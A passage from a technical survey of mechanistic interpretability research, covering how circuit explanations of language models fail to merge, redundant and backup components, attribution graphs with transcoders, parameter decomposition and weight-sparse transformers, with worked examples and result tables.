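For each operation, they searched for a small set of individual activations that reproduced the network's output. They replaced all other activations with their means over prompts for that operation. They then joined pairs of circuits by keeping every activation that appeared in either one. The full network gets at least 94% of strings exactly right on each of the six operations. The table shows how often the circuits and their unions did so:

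| Circuits joined | Operation tested | First alone | Second alone | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat, reverse | Echo | 6% | 0% | 78% |
| Swap, repeat | Reverse | 27% | 12% | 56% |
| Shift, echo | Copy | 16% | 83% | 94% |
| Swap, reverse | Reverse | 27% | 96% | 45% |
| Reverse, echo | Echo | 0% | 93% | 6% |
| Swap, repeat | Repeat | 0% | 86% | 0% |

Composition doesn't explain why the union can echo when neither circuit could, because repeating and reversing a string, in either order, never produces A B C D D. The full network can echo, and the union contains more of it than either circuit does, so the union may include enough of the activations used for echoing. Adding an equally large random set of activations to one circuit would help test this. Short strings may also explain some of the single circuits' scores. For example, swapping the ends of a three-symbol string reverses it,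 which could explain part of the swap circuit's 27% on reverse.

The failures are more informative about merging. When the swap circuit was added to the repeat circuit, the combination could no longer repeat strings, although the full network contains both circuits and repeats strings well. A union can therefore perform worse than both one of its component circuits and the full network. Even if two circuits each reproduce their own task, their union may not reproduce both.

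One likely reason is that the means contain part of the task. Every copying prompt includes the instruction to copy, so averaging over those prompts preserves the instruction. When Mondorf and colleagues gave the copy circuit prompts that asked for a swap, its match with the full network was 0.64 across all output positions, on a scale where 1 is perfect. At positions where copying and swapping require different symbols, the match was only 0.01, so the circuit mostly kept copying. Joining two circuits lets some of these fixed activations vary again but leaves the rest at values typical of one operation.

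The union also depends on the order of the circuits, because activations outside both circuits are replaced with their means on the first circuit's task. Joining swap to repeat therefore produces a different network from joining repeat to swap. Replacing activations with zeros removes this asymmetry, but the resulting circuits reproduce the network less well.

The search was unusually repeatable across random seeds. Five searches for the circuit that handles another operation, prepend, returned exactly the same activations. But the result still depended on the ablation method, since searches with mean ablation and zero ablation returned noticeably different circuits for the same operation.

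### Counting the explanations that pass

Most networks have too many subgraphs to check them all. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough to check exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran each possible circuit in isolation and found 85 that computed XOR without error.

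They next looked for ways to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. Suppose a neuron outputs a + b, where a and b are 0 or 1. The neuron computes "a or b" if any value above 0 counts as "on", and "a and b" if only values above 1 do. Both labels fit the same activations, and the number of possible combinations multiplies across neurons. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, for a total of 45,543.

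Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that match its intermediate variables. Several algorithms compute XOR. One computes "a or b" and "a and b" and checks that only the first is true, while another checks separately for "a but not b" and "b but not a". Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms and found 159 alignments with an IIA of 100%, including at least one for each, so a perfect score did not determine which algorithm the network used.

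As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. They skipped the densest circuits to save time, so the circuit-based counts are too low. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

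Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations for each gate, although adding more than four gates made no significant further difference. This is mildly encouraging for whole-model accounts, because a network trained on more tasks may allow fewer alternative explanations. But the researchers counted explanations for each gate separately, so they did not show how many joint accounts of all the gates remain.

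How serious the problem is depends partly on what counts as a conflict. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different neurons. By this standard, the labels "or" and "and" for the neuron above are incompatible, even though the description "outputs a + b" covers both. A network could also compute the same intermediate result in two places, and a merged account could include both computations. The thousands of explanations therefore include some partial descriptions of the same computation as well as real alternatives.

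Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies to their conclusion. A pragmatist could accept many explanations as long as each helps to predict or control the network. That may be enough for a single task, but a whole-model account must also correctly predict the effects of new interventions, and explanations that pass the same tests can disagree about those. One could also prefer the smallest circuit, but that would mean rejecting a completely different explanation for having one extra node, and simplicity did not single out one explanation in these experiments.

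The reply most relevant to merging circuits is a stricter form of causal abstraction, in which each explanation would have to account for all of the network's states and justify every component it leaves out. This nearly requires a whole-model account from the start, and it might still not produce a unique answer. Classical mechanics, for example, has two formulations that make the same predictions but describe different underlying quantities.

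Another possible objection is that these networks are too small to tell us about language models. Méloux and colleagues answer that anyone who expects the problem to disappear with scale needs to explain why. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues see the interchangeable copying circuits they found in Pythia as evidence that non-uniqueness persists in pretrained language models.

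### Causes that hide each other

When there are many valid circuits, researchers have to choose between them, but redundancy can also make separate searches miss a cause entirely. In their study of circuit completeness, Chen and colleagues call a node an OR gate if either input is enough, an AND gate if both are needed, and an ADDER gate if its inputs contribute independently.

Their toy example of an OR gate has two attention heads, A₁ and A₂, that each send the value 1 to a node B. If x is the sum of the values that arrive, B outputs

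1 − ReLU(1 − x)

where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. With both heads active, x is 2 and B outputs 1. With one head ablated to zero, x is 1 and B still outputs 1. With both ablated, B outputs 0.

If one researcher ablates only A₁ and another ablates only A₂, each sees no change and leaves out the head they ablated. The union of their circuits then contains neither head, and running it alone gives 0 instead of 1.

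Gradient-based methods such as EAP have the same problem. When both heads are active, a small change in x doesn't change B's output, so the gradient is zero and both edges score zero. ACDC keeps one of the two edges.

The other gates behave differently. For the AND gate, B outputs ReLU(x − 1). For the ADDER gate, B outputs ReLU(x) and A₂ sends 1.5 instead of 1:

| Active heads | OR | AND | ADDER |
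|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| A₁ only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A₂ only | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Since removing heads misses OR inputs and restoring them misses AND inputs, Chen and colleagues search in both directions. They classify an edge as AND if only removing it has an effect, OR if only restoring it does, and ADDER if both do. The two searches need to return about the same number of edges, or many ADDER edges will be misclassified.

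They tested these labels on IOI in GPT-2 small. As expected, removing one OR edge changed little, while removing one AND edge did about as much damage as removing two. OR gates mostly received edges from heads with the same function, and AND gates received them from heads with different functions. Induction heads, for instance, needed input from heads that detect repeated tokens and from heads that attend to the previous token.

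Searching in both directions also made repeated searches agree more. For IOI circuits with 1,000 edges, two Edge Pruning circuits differed on about 90 fewer edges on average. The reduction was only about 22 edges for ACDC and 5 for EAP, which had less random variation to begin with. Missing OR edges therefore explain some of the disagreement between searches.

Chen and colleagues suggest that these labels could also resolve conflicts between tasks, but leave this for future work. Suppose task A's circuit includes an edge that task B's circuit needs removed. If the edge belongs to an OR gate in task A, removing it leaves A intact because another edge can take over. This approach would help researchers build a circuit that performs both tasks, but a description of the intact network would still have to include the edge, since the network uses it.

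### Backup heads and joint ablation

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) relates these problems to an old puzzle in philosophy. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and either rock would break it. If both hit at once, the bottle would still have broken with only one throw, so a test that counts something as a cause only if removing it changes the outcome would count neither throw. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and the OR gate is an example. If Suzy's rock arrives first, Billy's would matter only if she hadn't thrown hers, which is called preemption.

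Backup heads are a case of preemption. Mueller notes that researchers had already found them in language models, but had not yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in large ones. The effects of similar components often add up, so each component has a measurable effect that a single ablation can detect. Chen and colleagues' later test on GPT-2 small does not settle whether simultaneous overdetermination occurs, because removing one edge and then two would produce the same pattern for a dormant backup as for an OR gate.

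Self-repair is common beyond IOI. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), knocking out one attention layer during factual recall caused another to increase its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports similar compensation for many individual heads in later layers. The compensation is imperfect, but it appears across model sizes and families and on ordinary text.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) look for backup components by ablating components in combination. As described earlier, GPT-2 small still does well on IOI without its three main name mover heads. But removing them together with the eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

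Their method starts with a set S of components whose role is already known. The score of another component u is

score(u) = (size of u's effect with S removed) − (size of u's effect with S present)

In the OR gate, if S contains only A₁, A₂ has no effect when S is present and an effect of 1 when S is removed, so A₂ scores 1, while an irrelevant component scores 0. Gong and colleagues prove that a component's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model cannot always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component.

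On IOI, a randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model. But only 8 of the 141 candidate heads were backups, and the average precision was 0.557, so many other heads were mixed in with the backups near the top of the ranking. The method depends on removing the right set of three heads, since removing other sets that did similar damage lowered the 94.1% to about 40%. Adding the heads the method found to the IOI circuit cut the circuit's incompleteness score from 0.47 to 0.24. Circuits completed this way also outperformed random completions of the same size in eight other models.

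Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, explain why separate measurements don't add up. Ablating a component in the intact model measures its effect when restored alone plus an interaction with the rest of the network:

interaction = Y(both) − Y(component only) − Y(rest only) + Y(neither)

Here Y is the output with the named parts active. If we treat A₁ as the component and A₂ as the rest, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the OR gate. Restoring A₁ alone has an effect of 1, so ablating it has an effect of 1 − 1 = 0. For the AND gate, the interaction is +1, and ablating A₁ has an effect that restoring it alone does not. For the ADDER gate, the interaction is 0 and both tests give the same effect.

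When researchers ablate several components together, every subset of two or more can add its own interaction effect. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million such subsets. Researchers can measure the combined effect by ablating all 26 heads at once, but they cannot predict it from ablating each head separately. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating all 144 heads in GPT-2 small reduced IOI performance less than ablating those 26 alone. Some of the other 118 heads must therefore lower performance when the circuit is ablated.

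They also found almost no interactions in 99 of 129 transformers compiled from known programs. Researchers often use compiled transformers to validate circuit searches, as Mondorf and colleagues did, but success on these networks is weak evidence that a method can handle redundancy in trained ones.

*Perturbation Probing* (2026) offers some evidence that adding single effects can still work as a first approximation. It ablates pairs of important neurons in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B and finds that the interactions are noisy and do not add up to a consistent correction. But it selects the neurons with the highest individual importance. If ablating either neuron in a redundant pair alone has no effect, neither is likely to be selected, so this test could easily miss the strongest interactions.

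Even for one fixed circuit, the measured effect depends on the type of intervention. In *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026), the effects of setting a whole circuit to zero and of patching it differed by 0.22 to 0.85 in all five cases. A search found no rule that predicts the sign of the interaction.

The IOI experiments by Gong and Vaidyanathan and their colleagues removed groups of heads that serve a single task. To test a merger of circuits for two tasks, a researcher could ablate each circuit separately and then both together, measuring both tasks each time. A merged account that recorded only the separate effects might not predict the joint result.

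### When effects do not carry along a chain

Joining circuits end to end creates a different difficulty. If A affects B in one circuit and B affects C in another, the merged graph contains a path from A to C, but A may still have no effect on C. Mueller illustrates this with another example from philosophy, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking, and the ducking caused the survival, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder.

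Let A be 1 if the boulder falls, B be 1 if the hiker ducks, and C be 1 if the hiker survives. Then

B = A and C = 1 − A · (1 − B)

If the boulder falls (A), keeping the hiker from ducking (B) changes C from 1 to 0, so B affects C. But C is 1 whether or not the boulder falls, because the falling boulder creates the danger and also makes the hiker duck, which removes it.

If A affects B and B affects C, A is guaranteed to affect C when A can give B every value B can take and every path from A to C passes through B. Attention heads and individual features rarely meet these conditions, because many components influence each of them and the residual stream lets information go around them. Mueller therefore recommends treating each edge in a circuit as a claim about its two ends only, so any longer path in a merged graph needs its own test.

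Requiring every node to affect the output is a poor solution because it can remove the explanation of how the network computes an important feature. Mueller gives an example from Pythia-70M, which continues numbered lists by predicting "4" after items 1, 2 and 3. An earlier circuit for this behaviour contained a layer-3 feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but no edges led into it. Mueller ran the search again with that feature's activation as the target instead of the model's output. The new circuit traced the feature back to layer-0 features for particular numbers, layer-1 features for sequences of numbers, and layer-2 features for increasing sequences.

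Joining the two circuits at the layer-3 feature gives a fuller explanation than either alone. It also adds features of doubtful relevance, such as one that responds to numbers inside citations, probably because citations were common in the prompts. Mueller suggests using more varied prompts to filter out such features, and testing the resulting explanation on prompts that differ from those prompts in controlled ways.

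## Building a whole-model description without merging circuits

Merging circuits is hard partly because each search uses its own nodes and edges. Some researchers instead first describe the whole network in simpler units, then treat a circuit as the subset of those units that matters for a particular prompt. Circuits taken from the same description share the same node definitions and connection strengths. The hard part is then finding a description that computes what the network computes and is still simple enough to read.

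### Replacing the MLP blocks

One approach has already reached a commercial language model. It replaces the MLP blocks with transcoders, which read the input of an MLP block and predict its output using only a few active features. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer version. A feature reads the residual stream x at one layer, and the activations of that layer's features are

a = JumpReLU(W · x)

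where W is a learned matrix and JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero. Each feature then contributes to the predicted output of the MLP block in its own layer and in every later layer.

Replacing all the MLP blocks in this way produces a "replacement model". Ameisen and colleagues built one for an 18-layer test model, with up to 10 million features, and one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with up to 30 million. The best replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original about 50% of the time. They measured this only on tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest text.

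To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model by adding each layer's prediction error back in and holding the attention patterns and normalization at their values from the original run. This model gives exactly the original output on that prompt, but another prompt needs different corrections. They compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and can diverge from it elsewhere.

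With attention and normalization fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum. The edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

A(s → t) = a(s) · w(s → t)

where a(s) is the activation of s on this prompt and w(s → t) is the strength of the connection. Adding up all the edges into t gives its value before the threshold. The result is an attribution graph. For a prompt that introduces the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" and opens a bracket with "N", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". In the graph, features for each of the last three words feed features that promote that word's first letter, and these feed features that promote "DAG". Pruning typically removes about nine in ten nodes and reduces the share of behaviour explained by about 20%.

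The graph describes the replacement model, so Ameisen and colleagues checked it by changing features in the original model. One feature's influence on another in the graph predicted the measured effect fairly well (rank correlation of 0.72). When they made the same change in the local replacement model and the original, the effects were similar one layer later, but the differences grew quickly over further layers.

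Fixing the attention patterns also hides part of the computation. If a prompt mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word. The same gap would affect IOI, because most of its known mechanism determines where heads attend.

Cross-layer features can also skip steps in the model's computation. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from ordinary single-layer transcoders contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version reduced the chain to features in layer 1. The shorter chain is easier to read, but the original model may build up the signal layer by layer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a toy model that computes known logical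 functions, where cross-layer transcoders can rewrite a multi-step computation as a sum of one-step computations and still match the model's behaviour.

Researchers could avoid the replacement by using the model's own neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features, and they trace circuits directly on the neurons. Neurons also don't change when someone trains a new dictionary. However, Ameisen and colleagues found transcoder features considerably easier to interpret than neurons, even after they ignored weak neuron activations.

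### Weights that hold for every prompt

An attribution graph is still a local result, because its edges depend on the activations for one prompt. But part of every connection is the same on all prompts. If s writes to the residual stream and t reads from it, the direct connection between them is

V(s → t) = (sum of the vectors s writes before t reads) · (the vector t reads)

This is a virtual weight like those in the first section, but it connects two features instead of two components. A complete table of virtual weights would look like a wiring diagram of the replacement model, apart from the connections that run through attention.

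Millions of features share a residual stream with only a few thousand dimensions, so their vectors inevitably overlap. As a result, almost every pair has a non-zero virtual weight, including pairs that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues call these accidental connections interference. When they listed the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the connected features had no clear relation to games.

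An invented example shows how this happens and how they try to correct it. Suppose feature t reads the vector (2, 1). Feature s writes (1, 0), u writes (1, 1) and v writes (−2, −1). The virtual weights into t are then 2 from s, 3 from u and −5 from v. The table gives the activations on four tokens, where t is active only if its total input is positive:

| Token | s | u | v | Input to t | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
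| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 9 − 10 = −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 − 5 = −3 | 0 |

The weight from u is larger than the weight from s, but u never succeeds in activating t. Ameisen and colleagues therefore multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how often the two features are active together:

TWERA(s → t) = V(s → t) · E[a(s) · a(t)] / E[a(t)]

Here E is the average over many tokens. TWERA stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. For s, the average of the products is 10/4 and the average of t is 6/4, so the score is 2 · 10/6, or about 3.3. The score for u is 0, which removes the misleading connection.

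The score for v is also 0, which is wrong because v is the only thing that keeps t inactive on token 4. A graph that contained only s and t would predict that t is active there. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a feature that reliably suppresses another is never active at the same time as its target, so co-activation can't distinguish suppression from interference. TWERA also gives high scores to some connections with tiny virtual weights, so it does more to the ranking than filter out noise.

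Restricting the inputs works better. Ameisen and colleagues took the 10,000 prompts that ask for the sum of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only features active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections made sense. Features for the numbers feed "lookup" features, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and these feed features for sums ending in 5. The lookup step is necessary because a feature's input adds together separate contributions from the two numbers. With a threshold of zero, a feature that responded to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would also have to respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so no feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers.

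This graph covers many prompts without merging, but only for one narrow task. Outside arithmetic, the features are often too specific to support a general account. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve.

### How much interference is there?

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, measured the problem in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP block with a transcoder of 4,096 features and wrote out all of the roughly 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs.

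They scored each weight in two ways. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the model's predicted probabilities. Helpfulness is how much the model's loss rises when they remove the weight, so a harmful weight has a negative score. For example, the model correctly completes "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E", but the largest direct weight from the token "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other paths outweigh it, so its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from the same token, and whenever it changes the output, it makes the prediction worse.

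Many weights were unnecessary. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. The most effective weights were nearly all helpful.

But a very large number of weights remained. In a random sample, 48% of weights had a positive average helpfulness, although some of these estimates were too uncertain to rule out zero. Keeping just enough weights to preserve 90% of the total helpfulness would still require 2.4% of them, or about 8 million, which is nearly three times the number of parameters in the original network. This kind of account fails the size test from the first section, even for a one-layer model.

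Turner and colleagues conclude that better filtering won't solve this. They suspect the same network could look much sparser in other units, for instance if tokens were grouped by language or part of speech, but they haven't found such units.

### Looking for patterns across many graphs

Other researchers have tried to generalise from attribution graphs instead of weights. Parekh's consensus method, described earlier, compares prunings of a single prompt's graph, so it can't generalise beyond that prompt.

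Circuit-Motifs, a community project by Michael J. Kenney listed by the attribution-graph platform Neuronpedia (2026), borrows a technique from biology. It counts small wiring patterns, called motifs, and compares the counts with those in randomized graphs. In all 99 attribution graphs Kenney analyzed, the feedforward loop, in which A influences C both directly and through B, was more common than expected by chance. The overall mix of motifs was similar across arithmetic, coding, factual recall and other tasks.

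This result is exploratory and helps little with building one account of the whole model, because two graphs can have identical motif counts without sharing any features. The counts describe wiring patterns that many circuits have in common, but not which nodes the circuits share or what those nodes do.

*Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi, 2025) automates the grouping of features with similar roles. An experienced researcher needs about two hours to interpret one attribution graph and spends much of that time on this grouping. Given a prompt, such as one about the capital of Texas, a language model suggests related concepts and writes new prompts, called probes, that keep the sentence structure but change the content. The software records where each feature is most active on each probe, then applies fixed rules to sort features into those that respond to a concept,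 those that respond to a relationship, and those that promote a particular output.

Birardi tested this on five prompts in Gemma-2-2B and compared the resulting subgraphs with the full graphs:

| Average over five prompts | Full graph | Grouped subgraph |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness (share of the input to nodes that the graph explains) | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Replacement (share of influence from prompt to output that passes through the graph's features) | 0.70 | 0.54 |

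Features grouped by the new method also behaved more alike than features grouped by geometric similarity. On one measure of how similar their activations were across probes, the new method's groups scored 0.76 and the geometric groups scored 0.13. That comparison favours the new method, though, because it groups features by the same kind of behaviour that the measure is based on.

Birardi's most useful result for merging came from swapping Texas for California in the prompts. Features in early layers often kept their roles, with 64% carrying over, while the features that promote a specific answer were mostly in later layers. If this holds more widely, circuits for related prompts could share their early nodes and differ mainly near the output. The evidence is correlational so far because Birardi did not ablate or patch any of the groups. The prompts also test only short factual associations.

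### Decomposing the parameters

Transcoders describe a model's activations using a second network with a different structure. Parameter decomposition instead splits the model's original weights into parts that sum to those weights. The goal is to find parts that each perform one simple computation, so that the model needs only a few of them on any input.

The first version was attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains that APD learns a set of components, each as large as the entire network, and trains them to sum to the original weights. On each input, it keeps only the k components with the highest attribution scores. APD works in toy models, but only for a narrow range of settings. The researcher must also choose k, the number of mechanisms active at once, which nobody knows in advance for a real model.

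*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced a cheaper method, SPD. It splits each weight matrix W into simple matrices called subcomponents:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent reads from one direction (v) and writes to another (u). A second network uses the activations to predict how important each subcomponent is on the current input, from 0 to 1. SPD then ablates the unimportant ones by random amounts and penalizes any change in the output. It was tested on toy models with known mechanisms.

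*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to the whole of a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Its method, VPD, adds an adversary that searches for the combination of "unimportant" subcomponents whose ablation does the most damage. Training then makes the decomposition more robust to that ablation.

The adversary matters because merging circuits can separate subcomponents that cancel each other out. Suppose that on prompt 1, subcomponent A raises the right answer's logit by 3 and subcomponent B lowers it by 3. Removing both changes nothing, so an ordinary circuit search could leave out both. If the circuit for prompt 2 includes A but not B, the union of the two circuits also contains A without B, and on prompt 1 it raises the logit by 3. Such cancellation could contribute to failures like the one Mondorf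 and colleagues found, where a union of circuits could no longer repeat strings.

VPD would count both A and B as important on prompt 1, because removing either one alone changes the output. In general, if S₁ and S₂ are the sets of important subcomponents for inputs x₁ and x₂, and f(x, S) is the output on x when the network uses only S, VPD aims for

f(x₁, S₁) ≈ f(x₁, S₁ ∪ S₂) and f(x₂, S₂) ≈ f(x₂, S₁ ∪ S₂)

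If this held for all inputs, taking the union of explanations would be a valid way to merge them. A researcher could explain single prompts, combine those explanations into accounts of narrow behaviours, and keep combining until they had an account of the whole model.

The requirement also rules out decompositions that have a separate component for every training example, where each component produces the right output on its example and does nothing else. Such a decomposition would match the network perfectly without explaining how it works. It fails VPD's test because its components would interfere with one another whenever several were active together.

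Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition of 24 weight matrices used about 10,000 subcomponents, of which an average of 205 were important at each position in the text. When they repeated it with between half and four times as many subcomponents available, the number used hardly changed. By contrast, transcoders given larger dictionaries used almost all the extra features, often by splitting existing ones. VPD is therefore less affected by the feature splitting described earlier.

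The next table shows how well the decomposed model predicts text. The last column gives the share of the original training compute after which the original model was equally good:

| Subcomponents kept | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important ones, plus random fractions of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with any importance | 2.94 | 12% |

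Loss falls slowly late in training, so a small increase in loss corresponds to a lot of training compute. Even so, the short explanations for individual inputs leave out a noticeable part of what the model learned.

Resistance to the adversary is the weaker result. The divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a harmful ablation, 25 after 160 steps, and 40 after 320. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore matter a lot. Perfect resistance may be too strict a requirement, because an adversary can exploit random noise in parts of the network that an explanation can reasonably omit. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much resistance merging requires. Unions of explanations for real prompts are probably less demanding than the worst case, so testing a large sample of them would be more informative than running the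 adversary for longer.

The decomposition found structure that a circuit of attention heads would miss. One head in the second layer looked like a standard "previous token head", but the behaviour came mainly from a pair of subcomponents that spanned several heads. Removing the interaction between them eliminated attention to recent tokens in all of those heads. If this is common, some conflicts over a head's role when circuits are merged arise because the head is the wrong unit of analysis.

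Much of the 67-million-parameter model remains unexplained. Bushnaq and colleagues traced only a few behaviours in detail, and they did not decompose the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and vectors to predictions. Their graphs show how strongly subcomponents influence one another but not the function that connects them, so nobody could compute the model's output from a graph alone. The description is also not clearly shorter than the network. Written out in full, 10,000 subcomponents take 15 to 38 million numbers, depending on which matrices they come from, compared with about 28 million in the original matrices. Any simplification must come from needing few subcomponents at a time and being able to say what each one does.

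### Training networks to be readable

A more drastic solution is to train a network that is easier to describe. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers at OpenAI on Python code, keeping only the largest entries in each weight matrix after every training step and setting the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then connects to only a few others, so it is harder for the model to spread a concept over many neurons.

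"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" (Gao et al., 2025) uses 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, and searches for the smallest circuit that can do each one. To test a circuit, it fixes everything outside the circuit at its average value. Circuits in a sparse model, where most weights are zero, were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same overall loss.

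The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. In a summary of the work, Leo Gao (leogao, 2025) describes the circuits as "global rather than datapoint dependent".

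Another circuit led to a prediction about new inputs. The model determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. A long list should dilute this average and cause the model to close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The full sparse model did make this error, and so did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a failure on prompts that were not used to find the circuit is stronger evidence for the explanation than a high score on the original task.

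Even these circuits explain only part of the model. The four main parts of the string-closing circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but the circuit uses only nine. A description of the whole model would have to explain the other 32 as well. The six main channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections. Gao and colleagues also found that only some nodes keep the same meaning across the entire training distribution.

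In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examined this more systematically by starting with single weights instead of tasks. They sampled non-zero weights from MLP blocks and ablated each one. A language model then used the passages where the predictions changed most to write short rules for when each weight matters, such as "the current token is a number from 200 to 299".

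They tested each rule by removing the weight everywhere except where the rule applied. For example, if the model's loss is 2.000 normally, 2.010 without the weight, and 2.002 with the weight restored only where the rule applies, the rule recovers 80% of the effect. They also restored the weight only where the rule did not apply, which should recover almost nothing. A rule passed if the first test recovered at least 75% of the effect, the second recovered no more than 25%, and the rule applied to no more than half of the text.

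On ten new samples of text, rules reliably passed for 15% of the non-zero weights in Gao and colleagues' sparse model and 9.6% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% in a comparable dense model and 0.4% in Pythia-70M. They passed for about a quarter of the sparse models' most influential weights. Unlike circuits for single tasks, these rules cover the whole training distribution. But they describe when a weight matters, not what it contributes, and most non-zero weights still have no adequate rule.

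### When small circuits mislead

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment on simple stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. But the circuits did not always describe what the model was doing. Drori changed a pronoun task so that "is" counted as correct after a male name and "when" after a female name. The model had no reason to learn this, but the search still found a circuit that was more than 95% accurate, with about 30 nodes compared with about 10 for the real pronoun task.

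Some nodes changed meaning when Drori removed the rest of the network. One was active on male names in the full model but responded to female names, with the opposite sign, in the circuit. In another case, the full model used an attention head to attend back to the name, while the circuit spread its attention evenly and relied on neurons that happened to respond only to names.

The clearest failure involved a simplified version of IOI in which the model completes a sentence with "him" or "her" to match the first of two people. The two people always had different genders in the search prompts, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The full model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it must have relied mainly on the first rule. Drori ran the search 100 times with different random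 starting points, and 77 runs met the target on the original prompts. Many of those circuits gave almost no probability to the right answer when the genders matched, so they were using the second rule.

These results count against the search more than against sparse training. Drori also set ablated nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Drori suspects that averages would have been more accurate, but would have required about 100 nodes for choosing a pronoun. Preferring the smallest circuit can therefore lead to the wrong explanation, even in a network designed to be easy to read.

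The other obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues could not keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and the November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists this as an open problem. Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's quotation-mark signal and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model's probability of producing the other type of quote rose sharply. This result is promising, but it tests only one signal and doesn't establish that the rest of the sparse model describes the dense one.

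### Is a complete account a sensible goal?

The ambitious view is that these are early steps towards understanding everything a network does. Turner and colleagues describe the hope that researchers could "read a neural network the way we read a computer program". Bushnaq and colleagues want explanations of small parts to add up until they cover the entire network. Gao and colleagues suggest building a series of readable models, up to one as capable as GPT-3. If transformers of all kinds learn similar circuits, researchers would learn from these models what to look for in larger ones.

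Some of the same researchers also argue for a more pragmatic goal, which is to explain only as much of a model as a particular purpose requires. Gao and colleagues think it would be prohibitively expensive to understand a leading model over all its training data. They propose training a sparse model to match a dense one only on an important set of inputs, such as those involving deception or refusal, and using the sparse model to support an argument that the dense one is safe. Bushnaq and colleagues similarly suggest testing a decomposition against the ablations researchers are likely to perform, rather than every ablation an adversary could choose.

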